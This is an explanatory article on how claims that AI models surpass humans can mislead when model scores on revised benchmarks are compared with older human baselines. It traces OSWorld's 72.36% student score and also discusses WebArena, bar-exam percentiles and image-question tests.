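# Comparing AI models with human scores across benchmark versions

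## What a claim that a model has surpassed humans compares

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks on which researchers test models under fixed conditions to compare them and track progress. Many benchmarks also have a human score, which some group of people earned on the tasks, and developers often announce that a model has surpassed humans when it scores higher. But benchmark makers correct wrong answers, remove broken tasks and write harder ones, and they do not always test people again afterwards. A developer may then compare a model's score on the revised tasks with a human score on the old ones. The gap between those scores reflects differences between the two versions of the benchmark as well as differences between the model and people.

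### Tasks, scorer and test set-up

In WorkBench, a benchmark of office work, a model operates a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, a customer database, a project board and website statistics, and it has 26 tools for reading and changing them. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) describes 690 tasks. In one of them, the model has to check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a half-hour meeting at the earliest free time the next day. When the model stops, a program compares the state of the office with the correct final state and passes or fails the attempt. This program is WorkBench's scorer, the general term for the program, answer key or judge that decides whether a response counts as correct. The test set-up is everything else around the tasks that can affect the result, including the instructions, the tools, the software that runs the model, the number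 of attempts and any limit on time or steps (20 steps per task in WorkBench).

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is scored and set up quite differently. Under the rules in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may run Python code while it works, must submit a short program that returns its answer, and must stop after a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

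The score itself is usually an average, as Burden sets out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024). With $N$ tasks, and $r_i$ for the model's mean result on task $i$ over however many attempts it gets,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

If every task is pass or fail and the model gets one attempt at each, its average score is the share of tasks it passes. The average measures performance, meaning the model's results on these tasks under these conditions. Burden distinguishes performance from the underlying capability, or competence, which evaluators have to infer.

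Changing the scorer or the set-up can move a model's score even when the model stays the same. According to a note in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the company's earlier model GPT-5.3-Codex went from 64.7% to 74.0% on a test of computer use with a setting that preserves the original resolution of images. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) regraded 800 recorded runs on airline customer-service tasks under newer criteria. The verdict changed in 77 runs, individual models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

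A benchmark's name can refer to more than one test. A benchmark version is one fixed combination of tasks, answer key, scorer and test conditions released under that name. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, accordingly treats every result as an observation that a model, an instrument and a protocol produce together at a particular time.

### Why benchmarks change

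Many benchmark revisions correct errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more because 42% of the collection had errors. Models failed some WorkBench tasks for following the instructions, because the wording had "more than" where the answer key held the result for "less than". In 56 other tasks a model could draw the right chart and still fail, because the end date in the file name was one day later than the scorer expected. Errors can be much more common among the tasks that models get wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed in a programming benchmark. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject working solutions.

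A benchmark also becomes less useful once the best models solve nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. The best agent completed 43% of WorkBench tasks in 2024 and 98% in June 2026, so the benchmark is now little help in telling the strongest models apart. Something similar happened to OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and the benchmark's makers then wrote a far harder successor. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours for its 108 tasks, compared with roughly two minutes for those in the original.

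Another reason is that any model trained since 2024 may have seen the answers during training. WorkBench's tasks and answer keys have been public on GitHub, a code-sharing site, since that year, and there is no private set. Styles and Miller therefore have no clean way to tell whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out. They want the next version to include tasks that are never published.

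Some benchmarks also change without being revised, because their tasks run on live websites. About 10% of OSWorld tasks do, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld*. XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, lists problems that arise over time, such as a shop starting to require proof that visitors are human, a site blocking the visitor's network address, or a car-rental company redesigning its pages. The task then becomes harder or impossible until someone repairs or replaces it, even though its wording hasn't changed.

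Testers can measure how much a revision matters by running the same model on both versions. Styles and Miller did this with GPT-4, which scored 49% on the old WorkBench and 57% on the corrected one. This eight-point difference is a version effect, a change in score that comes from the revision alone, with the same person or model tested. It is larger than many of the leads that developers announce.

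### What belongs to a human score

People's scores depend on the test in the same way. A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people on a particular benchmark version under particular conditions, and it is hard to interpret if any of these is not stated. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, asks that people do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests in chemistry and biology, asks developers to disclose any important difference between the human test and the AI one.

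In practice, comparisons have often been less strict. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that people and systems had mostly answered different questions on SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests. In the worst case, people answered 100 questions, 3% of the test set, while the systems answered the whole set. Many benchmarks have no human baseline at all. The audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) found a human baseline in 49 of 101 reports on vision-language benchmarks. Where a baseline exists, Costa warns against treating a single historical score as if it were fixed for all humans.

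### Four measurements and one subtraction

A benchmark that has been revised once has two versions, and humans and models can each take both, which gives four possible scores. Let $H$ be the human score and $M$ the model's.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People | $H_{\text{old}}$ | $H_{\text{new}}$ |
| Model | $M_{\text{old}}$ | $M_{\text{new}}$ |

A typical announcement compares a model's score on the new version of a benchmark, $M_{\text{new}}$, with a human score on the old version, $H_{\text{old}}$. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified with human performance of 72.4%, which its footnote attributes to the paper on the original OSWorld. A human score measured on one version and used for comparison on another is a carried-forward baseline.

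The announced gap is $M_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}}$. Subtracting $H_{\text{new}}$ and adding it back changes nothing, and grouping the terms gives

$$M_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}} = (M_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{new}}) + (H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}}).$$

The first term on the right is the like-for-like gap, the model's score minus the human score when both come from the same version. Most readers take an announcement to be about this number. The second term is the version effect on people, or how much their score would change because the test changed. The equation holds whatever the four numbers are, but calling the second term a version effect assumes that both human scores come from the same people or from comparable groups tested in the same way. If students took the old version and professionals took the new one, the term would also include the difference between the two groups.

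Take an invented benchmark of 100 computer tasks. People solved 72% of the original version. The makers then repair a number of tasks whose scorer had rejected correct work, nobody tests people again, and a year later a model scores 75%. Its developer announces a lead of three points. Suppose that people would have scored 80% on the repaired version, since they too had been losing marks to the faulty scorer. Then

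$$75 - 72 = (75 - 80) + (80 - 72), \quad\text{or}\quad 3 = -5 + 8.$$

The model trails people by five points on the new version, but it appears to lead by three because the comparison uses the old human score, which the repairs would raise by eight points. The announced lead is compatible with any value of $H_{\text{new}}$, so it doesn't show whether the model is ahead. If people would score 73% on the new version, the model is ahead by two points, and if they would score 75%, the two are level. An announced lead holds only if the revision would raise the human score by less than the lead. That condition is hard to meet for a three-point lead, given that the WorkBench corrections alone raised GPT-4's score by eight points.

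Comparing scores across versions can also understate a model's lead. If the model again scores 75% on the new version and people scored 72% on the old one, but the revision made the tasks harder, people might score only 60% on the new version. The like-for-like gap would then be 15 points and the version effect on people minus 12, while the lead the developer could announce would still be only 3 points.

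When a new version of a benchmark is much harder, comparing a model's score on it with the old human score can make the model look far behind people. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, about fifty points below the 72.4% that people scored on the original benchmark. But people earned that score on tasks that mostly take a couple of minutes, and it doesn't show how many 1.6-hour workflows they would finish without a mistake under the same all-or-nothing scoring. The model may well be behind, but measuring the gap requires a human score on the new tasks.

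Researchers can repair a mismatched comparison by testing people on the new version or by running the model on the old one. Both give a like-for-like gap. Running the model on the old version, which gives $M_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{old}}$, is usually cheaper, but it brings back whatever the revision was meant to remove. If the old answers have leaked, the model may have seen them, and if the old scorer was faulty, it may have penalised people and the model to different degrees.

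### Which humans a "superhuman" model has passed

So far $H$ has been a single number, but people's scores differ, and a model can score above some people and below others on the same tasks. Calling a model "superhuman" leaves open which people it is being compared with. The choice of these people, the reference group, can matter as much as the choice of benchmark version. In *ExAct* (2025), a benchmark in which the test-taker watches videos of physical skills and judges the technique, people without special training scored 60–70%. Coaches and professionals with more than ten years' experience often exceeded 80%, and reached about 95% in soccer and bouldering. A model that scored 75% would be better than the average person but worse than the average expert.

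Older AI milestones compared systems with the best people alive. IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at chess, and IBM's Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Declerck and colleagues contrast those matches with language benchmarks, whose makers often estimated a vague "human baseline" and treated it as the level to beat. Burnell and colleagues suggest reporting where a system falls within the distribution of a human sample, such as above the median or at the 99th percentile. They point out that even a representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, so the top scorer in a study may be far below the best person in the world.

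A human baseline can also be higher than any one person's score. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, at least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the expert baseline for that task. Different experts may produce the best attempts on different tasks, so perhaps none of them could match the whole baseline alone.

A model can also be compared with people working in teams. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which eight teams of four or five strong mathematics students and subject experts had 4.5 hours and internet access to work on 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the best team solved about 26%. Pooling the teams' answers, so that a problem counts as solved if any team solved it, gives about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, a 2025 model that newer ones have long overtaken,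 solved 22%, which is above the average team's score but below the best team's and well below the pooled score. Whether the model surpassed the humans therefore depends on the aggregation rule, which is the method for turning many people's answers into one score. Epoch AI thought the pooled score was too generous to people because it gave them up to eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one.

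## Tracing the human score to its source in the OSWorld case

Writers often copy a human score from one document to the next for years, so checking a comparison starts with finding the test that produced the score. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, is a good example. Its human score dates from 2024 and is still used, although the benchmark's makers have since addressed hundreds of problems in the tasks.

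### From the announcement back to the students

In March 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.4's 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified as "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The claim's footnote leads to the original paper, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which gives the human score as 72.36%.

Xie and colleagues assembled 369 tasks for a computer running Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. Of these, 268 involve a single application, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or an image editor, and 101 involve several. One task is to delete all of Amazon's cookies from the browser. Another is to use a payment record to find the email addresses of people who haven't paid their tuition and add them to a draft reminder. Thirty tasks are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature the software doesn't have, and the correct response is to report that the task can't be done.

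Xie and colleagues describe the human test in only a few sentences. Computer science students attempted every task. They had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. The researchers recorded how long each task took and whether the result was correct. The median time was 111.94 seconds, and a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Xie and colleagues do not state in that passage how many students took part, whether they had a time limit, or whether the program that grades models also graded them.

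The paper breaks the human score down by type of software. Its statistics also give each type's share of the tasks, so a reader can work out how many tasks there are of each type.

| Type of task | Tasks | Human score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 75.00% | 18 |
| Office software | 117 | 71.79% | 84 |
| Everyday software (browser, email, video) | 78 | 70.51% | 55 |
| Professional software (code and image editors) | 49 | 73.47% | 36 |
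| Several applications | 101 | 73.27% | 74 |
| All | 369 | 72.36% | 267 |

Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks, as it would if each task had been scored once as pass or fail. Partial credit or averaging over several students would almost certainly have produced fractions somewhere. The human score therefore seems to rest on 369 single verdicts. We can't tell from it how much the result would change with other students.

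The students did well on short tasks and much worse on long ones. In the paper's preprint, they passed 84.91% of the tasks that took up to a minute, 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, and 49.57% of those that took longer. The longest tasks account for 58 of the students' 102 failures. Epoch AI suspects that many of the long times came from students learning unfamiliar programs, such as the image editor GIMP. Xie and colleagues did not analyse why the students failed, and Epoch AI assumes a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and invalid tasks.

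The tasks were still changing while the students took them. Xie and colleagues kept repairing tasks as they found problems during the human test and the first model runs, and they spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Their account of these repairs doesn't mention whether students repeated the affected tasks, so the 72.36% score may not apply exactly even to the version that the lab released in 2024.

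### How OSWorld scores a task

Each OSWorld task has its own grading script. When the test-taker finishes, the script fetches the relevant part of the computer's state, such as the browser's cookies or a saved spreadsheet, and compares it with what the task requires. In the Amazon task, it checks that no cookies from amazon.com are left. The benchmark has 134 checking functions because a presentation needs different checks from an email. The script grades only the final state, so the test-taker can reach it by any route.

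The script returns a number between 0 and 1, and some tasks give partial credit. *Work2Skill* (2026) points out that OSWorld's official reporting averages these numbers and calls the result a "success rate". The 2024 results already included partial credit. Mixtral scored 0.09% on the 101 tasks that use several applications, although one full pass would have been worth about 1%.

Models' scores thus include partial credit, for example for getting most of a document right, while the students' score apparently doesn't. This favours models by an unknown amount, which depends on how many tasks each group got partly right. *OSWorld 2.0*, from the same makers as the original benchmark, overlooks the partial credit and describes the original scoring as pass or fail.

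### What OSWorld-Verified changed

XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, 15 months after the original. According to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent roughly two months working through more than 300 pieces of feedback. Much of it came from companies whose models are tested on the benchmark, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI.

Some repairs made instructions more precise. Certain image tasks now specify the PNG format and allow only GIMP's built-in features, and others forbid opening a separate web browser. Booking tasks were out of date, so the lab extended their booking periods from four months to eight or more and replaced places that were no longer available. The lab also replaced a ticket website that blocked automated visitors with a similar site.

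Other repairs made scorers accept answers they had wrongly rejected. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the empty line between them, while formatting them one at a time does not. XLANG Lab decided to accept either method. Spreadsheet checks now ignore differences such as a dollar sign in a currency field, and colour checks allow a range of shades. When a task asks for two data files to be joined but doesn't mention their header rows, any valid treatment of the headers earns full marks. The lab had also classed one customisation of the code editor VS Code as impossible, then learned that models could do it with an extension.

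Looser scoring would probably have helped the students too. Anyone who lost a mark in 2024 for spacing the empty line the wrong way would now get it. The tighter instructions could raise or lower human scores, because they prevent misunderstandings but also rule out some solutions. Nobody has measured the net effect on people. XLANG Lab ran a range of models on the revised tasks but kept a human score of "~72% from our original study". It divided the best system's 60.76% by that figure and concluded that the system had reached 84.4% of human capability.

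OpenAI's comparison eight months later therefore followed the practice of the benchmark's makers. On their official site, they rightly ask anyone who runs the latest version to compare the results with the new benchmark results, but the same page still gives 72.36% as the human score.

The number of tasks isn't fixed either. Eight tasks use Google Drive and sometimes fail to start, so the official site lets testers leave them out and run the other 361. The students' score on those 361 could be anywhere from 71.7% to 74.0%, depending on how many of the eight they passed. *Work2Skill* uses 286 of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, and the human score on those could differ by more.

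### What Epoch AI found in the tasks

XLANG Lab and Epoch AI disagree about what the July 2025 revision changed. XLANG Lab writes that it mainly changed scorers, to keep scores continuous, and rewrote instructions only when it had to. Epoch AI reports that the revision changed most of the instructions as well as most of the scorers. The difference matters for the human score because researchers can apply a looser scorer to old human answers, if someone kept them, but need people to attempt a task again when its instruction changes. Readers can count the changes in the lab's fix log.

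Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions had changed again since the July 2025 release, though the name stayed the same. Two OSWorld-Verified results obtained months apart may therefore come from different versions. Many people also shorten "OSWorld-Verified" to "OSWorld", so readers may not be able to tell from the name alone whether a score comes from the version before or after the July revision.

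One of the audit's two authors inspected every task, and the other reviewed a random sample. They found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which they consider a normal rate for AI benchmarks. In one task, the answer key contains the wrong number. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the scorer also requires a time of noon on both days, which isn't in the instruction. Some errors let bad work pass. For example, when a user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, the scorer would accept an unreadable 10%.

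*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 57 OSWorld runs that the scorer had failed. It judged 47 of the failures genuine and attributed eight to scoring mistakes and two to broken tasks. If the students' 102 failures had included wrong verdicts at the same rate, their corrected score would be about 77%, above GPT-5.4's 75.0%. This figure is only illustrative, because the audit covered a small number of failures by AI agents, which may fail for different reasons than students do. The audit also did not look for undeserved passes, which would lower the corrected score.

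Epoch AI's other main finding is that a model can pass nearly half of the tasks with little or no clicking. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill each blank cell in a table with the value above it. A student would probably do this in the spreadsheet program, while a model can write a short script that edits the file, and the scorer accepts either. Epoch AI notes that models with tools for running code score considerably higher on the official results table than those that use only the graphical interface.

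### A lead smaller than the effect of one setting

GPT-5.4's announced lead over the students was 2.6 points. The image-resolution setting described earlier raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 9.3 points, from 64.7% to 74.0%. This moved the model from almost eight points below the human score to slightly above it. On OpenAI's own figures, most of the progress past the human score came from this change of set-up, and GPT-5.4 added one more point.

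The new setting may well be fairer, since a person at the screen sees it in full detail. But if OpenAI had kept the old setting, it could in good faith have published a different headline about the same model.

Step limits can matter even more. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results table, which lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Xie and colleagues allowed models 15 steps in 2024 but mention no step limit for the students.

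Extra attempts also raise scores. Agent S3, a system from Simular that runs on other developers' models, scored 62.6% with GPT-5 and one run per task, and 69.9% when it could draw on ten runs. A ten-run version that also used Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6% in December 2025. It was the first entry on the official table to exceed the students' score, three months before OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.4 doesn't appear in Yutori's copy of the table, so its 75.0% is OpenAI's own measurement.

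### Newer model scores and the same human score

Models have since moved much further ahead. On 7 August 2026, according to Yutori, the best score by a model without extra code tools was 86.0%, from Claude Fable 5. An agent from Intelligence Indeed, which can also write code, scored 90.2%. Leads of 14 to 18 points are much harder to attribute to the revision than a lead of 2.6, since the repairs would have to turn about half of the students' failures into passes just to bring them level with Claude Fable 5. The case that models now outscore those students is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the lead is still uncertain because the human score is from 2024.

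No one appears to have published a new human success rate for OSWorld-Verified. Despite its name, *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar and colleagues, 2025) measures the efficiency of AI agents. It provides a handmade sequence of actions that solves each of the 369 tasks, and reports that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. These prepared solutions don't show how often a person would succeed at a task they were seeing for the first time.

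Researchers keep citing the original human score. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (July 2026) reports that agents exceed 85% on OSWorld-Verified and so surpass the human baseline, which is the 72.36% from the original test. *OS-Omni* (November 2026), a benchmark that covers five operating systems, uses the same human score as a reference.

*OS-Omni* also reuses the students' time. It reports that people needed 200.97 seconds per task on the new benchmark, 1.80 times OSWorld's 111.94 seconds, but the first number is an average and the second is a median. Some OSWorld tasks took the students 15 minutes or more, and these raise an average much more than a median. The average time on OSWorld was therefore probably well above 111.94 seconds, and the ratio of the two averages is probably smaller than 1.80.

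### What OSWorld 2.0 reports about people

XLANG Lab and its collaborators could have set a new human baseline when they released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, but their main results give a completion time for people and no human success rate. The median time is about 1.6 hours for skilled users, and they estimate that 69.6% of the 108 tasks would take such a user more than an hour.

Before release, two annotators completed each new task from start to finish to check that the instructions were sufficient and the scoring sensible, and the makers revised or removed tasks that proved infeasible or ambiguous. Those attempts can't serve as a human baseline, because a task had to be solvable to stay in the benchmark. The annotators' success rate would therefore be high by construction, and a poor measure of how a newcomer would do with one try.

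The completion times have a similar problem. *OSWorld 2.0* describes the new tasks as about 48 times as long as the old ones, but the old median time came from students who didn't know the software. Skilled users would presumably have finished the old tasks faster, so the ratio for them is probably higher than 48.

OSWorld 2.0 will be easier to trace in one respect, because its releases are dated. All the published model runs used v2026.06.24. If someone later tests people on that release, readers will be able to tell that the human and model scores come from the same version.

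### Questions to ask about any human score

The same search works for other benchmarks. It usually takes the announcement's footnotes, the original paper and a record of changes, and these questions help to direct it:

1. Who tested the people? Follow the citations until you reach a description of the test itself. If they end at another announcement or a results table, the source is still missing.
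2. Which version did the people take? Look for the release date and the number of tasks, and check whether the makers were still editing tasks during the test.
3. What does the number measure? It may be a success rate or a time, a mean or a median. Multiplying a percentage by the number of tasks can reveal whether it includes partial credit.
4. Who were the people, and what did they know beforehand? Note how many there were, whether they had a time limit, and how many of them attempted each task.
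5. Did the same scorer grade people and models? A person who marks answers by eye may forgive things that a script rejects.
6. What has changed since? A log of fixes is the best evidence, and an outside audit is useful where the makers' summary is vague. Changes can continue after the last one with a name of its own.
7. Which version and set-up did the model have? Record the date, the number of tasks, the limits on steps, the number of attempts, the tools and any special settings.
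8. Has anyone tested people again? Search for a later study with new participants. A recent paper that repeats the old score adds a citation, and the measurement is as old as before.

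## Who was tested and under what conditions

Two groups of computer science students have attempted tasks from WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a forum, a map and other websites. According to *WebArena* (2023), five graduate students completed 78.24% of the tasks they attempted. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave some WebArena tasks to students as a comparison for OSWorld, and those students completed 88%. A model that completes 83% would therefore score above the first group but below the second.

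The graduate students attempted 170 tasks, each built from a different template, while Xie and colleagues sampled 100. Neither study has an obvious flaw, but one set of tasks may have been harder, and one group of students may have been more experienced or careful.

The students' failures don't support very well the view in *WebATLAS* (2025), a paper on a web agent, that the 78% is a sign that many WebArena tasks are impossible. The students failed 37 of the 170 tasks, and in half of those they misread the request or left something out, for example by giving a travel distance instead of a travel time. WebArena also includes some deliberately impossible tasks, and the students recognised every one in their sample. The 88% in the later test also suggests that people can do more of the tasks than the first score implies. However, *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 tasks, repaired faulty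 scoring and clarified ambiguous instructions. Both human scores come from before those repairs, so the scorer could have rejected correct work in either test.

### The reference group

The choice of reference group matters most directly for a percentile, which is the share of the group that scored lower. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4, then its newest model, had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Law graduates in the United States take the bar exam to qualify as lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, took the model's reported score of 298 and compared it with several groups of candidates. These are the resulting percentiles:

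| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates in February | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 90th-percentile figure came from the February 2019 sitting in Illinois, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, a news report on the dispute. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2023, 62% of first-time candidates passed, compared with 35% of repeat candidates. The July sitting is a better comparison, although about 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeating the exam.

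The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, so Martínez had to estimate them for first-time candidates. The estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Its average, 287.6, is twice the official average for the multiple-choice half, and its spread comes from New York's pass rate. On this curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below 298, and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. The share of successful candidates who score below GPT-4 is then

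$$\frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.45 .$$

The article's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th. Its detailed table lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so the 45th is probably correct for 298.

The researchers who first calculated the 90th percentile reject Martínez's conclusion, VnExpress reports. Although the bell curve is an approximation, an exam sitting made up mostly of people who had failed before doesn't represent lawyers or typical law graduates well. The choice of comparison group alone halved GPT-4's percentile, while its score stayed at 298. Martínez also doubts the essay score, because the graders compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers instead of using the official marking guidelines. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, so the case is now useful mainly as a lesson in method.

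The right comparison group depends on the claim. To say that a model matches qualified lawyers on the exam, a developer needs to compare it with people who passed. For a claim about typical law graduates, the better group is all first-time candidates, including those who failed.

Claims about general ability need a broader group. In their 2026 proposal for Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues recommend a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They want to capture the full range of human ability and also predict how systems will do in situations that require adult knowledge and schooling. The education requirement probably raises the human score somewhat compared with a sample of all adults, but the score will still be far below that of specialists on specialist tasks.

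On some benchmarks, a representative sample of people would be very easy to beat. WebArena includes tasks about merge requests, which are proposals to add changes to a shared code project, and its makers acknowledge that an average user may not know what these are. A model could beat a representative sample on such tasks and still be worse than any working programmer. Specialists are harder to beat, but they are expensive, and a developer who tests only specialists can't say how the model compares with people in general.

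*Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2024) advises researchers to name the human population they compare models with. Psychologists rely too heavily on participants from rich, educated, industrialised societies, and a "human" score from one of these groups may not apply to other populations.

### Recruitment and the number of people

In practice, researchers test people they can reach. Colleagues and computer science students are usually comfortable with software and willing to make an effort, which tends to raise the human score. Anonymous online workers have more varied backgrounds and are easier to recruit in large numbers, but some of them hurry or stop paying attention, which lowers the score. *GAIN* (2026) tests judgement about when to follow a rule, depart from it or refer the decision to someone else. The researchers recruited online workers aged 23 or over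 with work experience. They excluded students and full-time homemakers, presumably because people learn this kind of judgement on the job.

Testing more people doesn't push the score in any particular direction, but it makes the result depend less on who happened to take part. That dependence can be large, as Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, found. They wanted to know how AI agents cope when a website misbehaves, so they built imitations of sites such as Gmail, Amazon and Reddit, and paired each task on the normal site with the same task on a site with an added fault. Four people, all research collaborators, did 140 of the tasks. Each person had 35 of them on the normal sites, and these were their pass rates:

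| Person | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 88.6% | 85.7% |
| A2 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| A3 | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| A4 | 60.0% | 74.3% |
| All four | 76.4% | 80.7% |

The strongest agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 72.1% of all 519 tasks on the normal sites. It would have seemed 12 points better than humans if A4 had been the only person tested, and more than 16 points worse if A1 had been. The four people did different tasks, which may explain part of the spread in their scores.

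To check how stable the results were, four other people repeated 35 of the tests, some on normal sites and some on faulty ones. Their results matched the original person's in 68.6% of cases. That is not much better than chance, since two people who each pass 78% of tasks, about the average here, would agree 66% of the time if their failures were unrelated. The comparison is rough because it covers only 35 pairs and assumes that the four people passed at a similar rate. Still, it suggests that one person's failure is a poor predictor of whether the next person will fail the same task.

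With a fixed budget, researchers have to choose between covering more tasks and having more people do each one. The human scores for WebArena and OSWorld seem to rest on one verdict per task. This covers many tasks, but readers can't tell whether a failure came from a hard task or a careless attempt. In *GAIN*, seven people judged each of the 1,200 scenarios, giving 8,400 decisions. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard recommends using the precision a study needs to calculate the number of participants in advance.

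### Instructions, examples and practice

People usually get an explanation before a test and sometimes a chance to practise, which favours them if models get less preparation. Lampinen examined a case of this in a 2022 study of nested sentences, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "the keys that the man by the cabinets holds are old". The reader has to remember that "are" belongs with "keys". People had received training on the task that the models had not, which made the models look worse than they were. Ivanova cites this study to support a general rule that researchers should test people and models under the same conditions by default, and justify and highlight any exceptions.

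The same instructions can affect people and models differently. WebArena gave models largely the same guidelines as people, including a sentence telling them to stop if they believed a task was impossible. GPT-4 then declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, a problem the students did not have. Without that sentence, GPT-4's overall score rose from 11.7% to 14.4%, although it recognised fewer of the tasks that really were impossible. Identical wording is the easiest rule to check, but researchers who want to measure the best that people and models can do may need to adapt the instructions to each.

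Worked examples can matter more. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice part of the bar exam with only a request to answer the question, it got 70.9% right. With tailored instructions and several sample questions and answers, it got 79.5%, which moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among candidates who passed the exam. Bar candidates normally prepare with practice questions, so there is a good case for giving them to the model too. But the bare request is closer to how a member of the public might ask a chatbot a legal question.

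Practice on the test itself also raises human scores. In the study by Yin and colleagues, each person repeated every task immediately after the researchers reset the website. The average pass rate on the normal sites rose from 76.4% to 80.7%, and the median time fell from 75.7 seconds to 32.3. The gap between the best and worst person shrank from about 29 points to 11, mainly because the two weaker people improved. The strongest person passed one fewer task the second time.

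Yin and colleagues compare the model's score of 72.1% with people's score on their second attempt, 80.7%, and report that people are ahead. But the model starts every run without any memory of earlier ones. On their first attempt, people lead by 4.3 points instead of 8.6, so half of the reported lead comes from practice that the model didn't have.

Yin and colleagues point out that even on a first attempt, participants may have experience from using the real versions of these websites in daily life. The OSWorld students, by contrast, had never used the software before. Novices show how well people find their way around an unfamiliar program, which is useful if the model is also meant to handle unfamiliar software. Experienced users are a better comparison for a model meant to take over their routine work, and they will usually score higher.

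### Time and tools

Extra time generally raises human scores, and *HumanVQA* measured how much it does so for questions about images. A hundred people recruited online answered questions from ten benchmarks. They saw some images for 80 milliseconds, long enough to get the gist but generally too short to move the eyes, and others for as long as they liked. They read some questions before seeing the image and others afterwards. Every question appeared under all four combinations of viewing time and question order. Each had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

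| | Question after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Image shown for as long as the person likes | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Human scores in the best and worst conditions differ by 14 points on average, and by 24 points on the RealWorldQA benchmark. Knowing the question in advance helped most when people had time to look for the answer. Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher than people who had only glimpsed the image, but six scored higher than people who had read the question first and taken their time. Yet only one of the 101 benchmark reports the researchers audited mentions a time limit for its human participants.

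The researchers recommend showing people the question first and letting them look at the image for as long as they want, since models also receive the question and the image together. A short time limit makes sense when speed is part of the skill or when the study is about what people take in at a glance, but it is a poor basis for a general claim that a model sees better than people.

The tools people can use may affect their scores as much as the time they have. V\*, one of the ten benchmarks, tests whether someone can find small details in large images. Its makers reported a human score of 98.95%, but in *HumanVQA* people reached only 60.6% on V\* questions even in the easiest condition. The images were at most 6.7 inches wide, and participants couldn't zoom in. On one V\* question, 13 of 14 models of the most common type gave the right answer, while no more than two of five people did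 in any condition. The details may have been too small to see on the screen. The two human scores also come from different selections of questions, but being unable to enlarge the image is plainly a disadvantage. *HumanVQA* therefore recommends allowing zoom on such tasks or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

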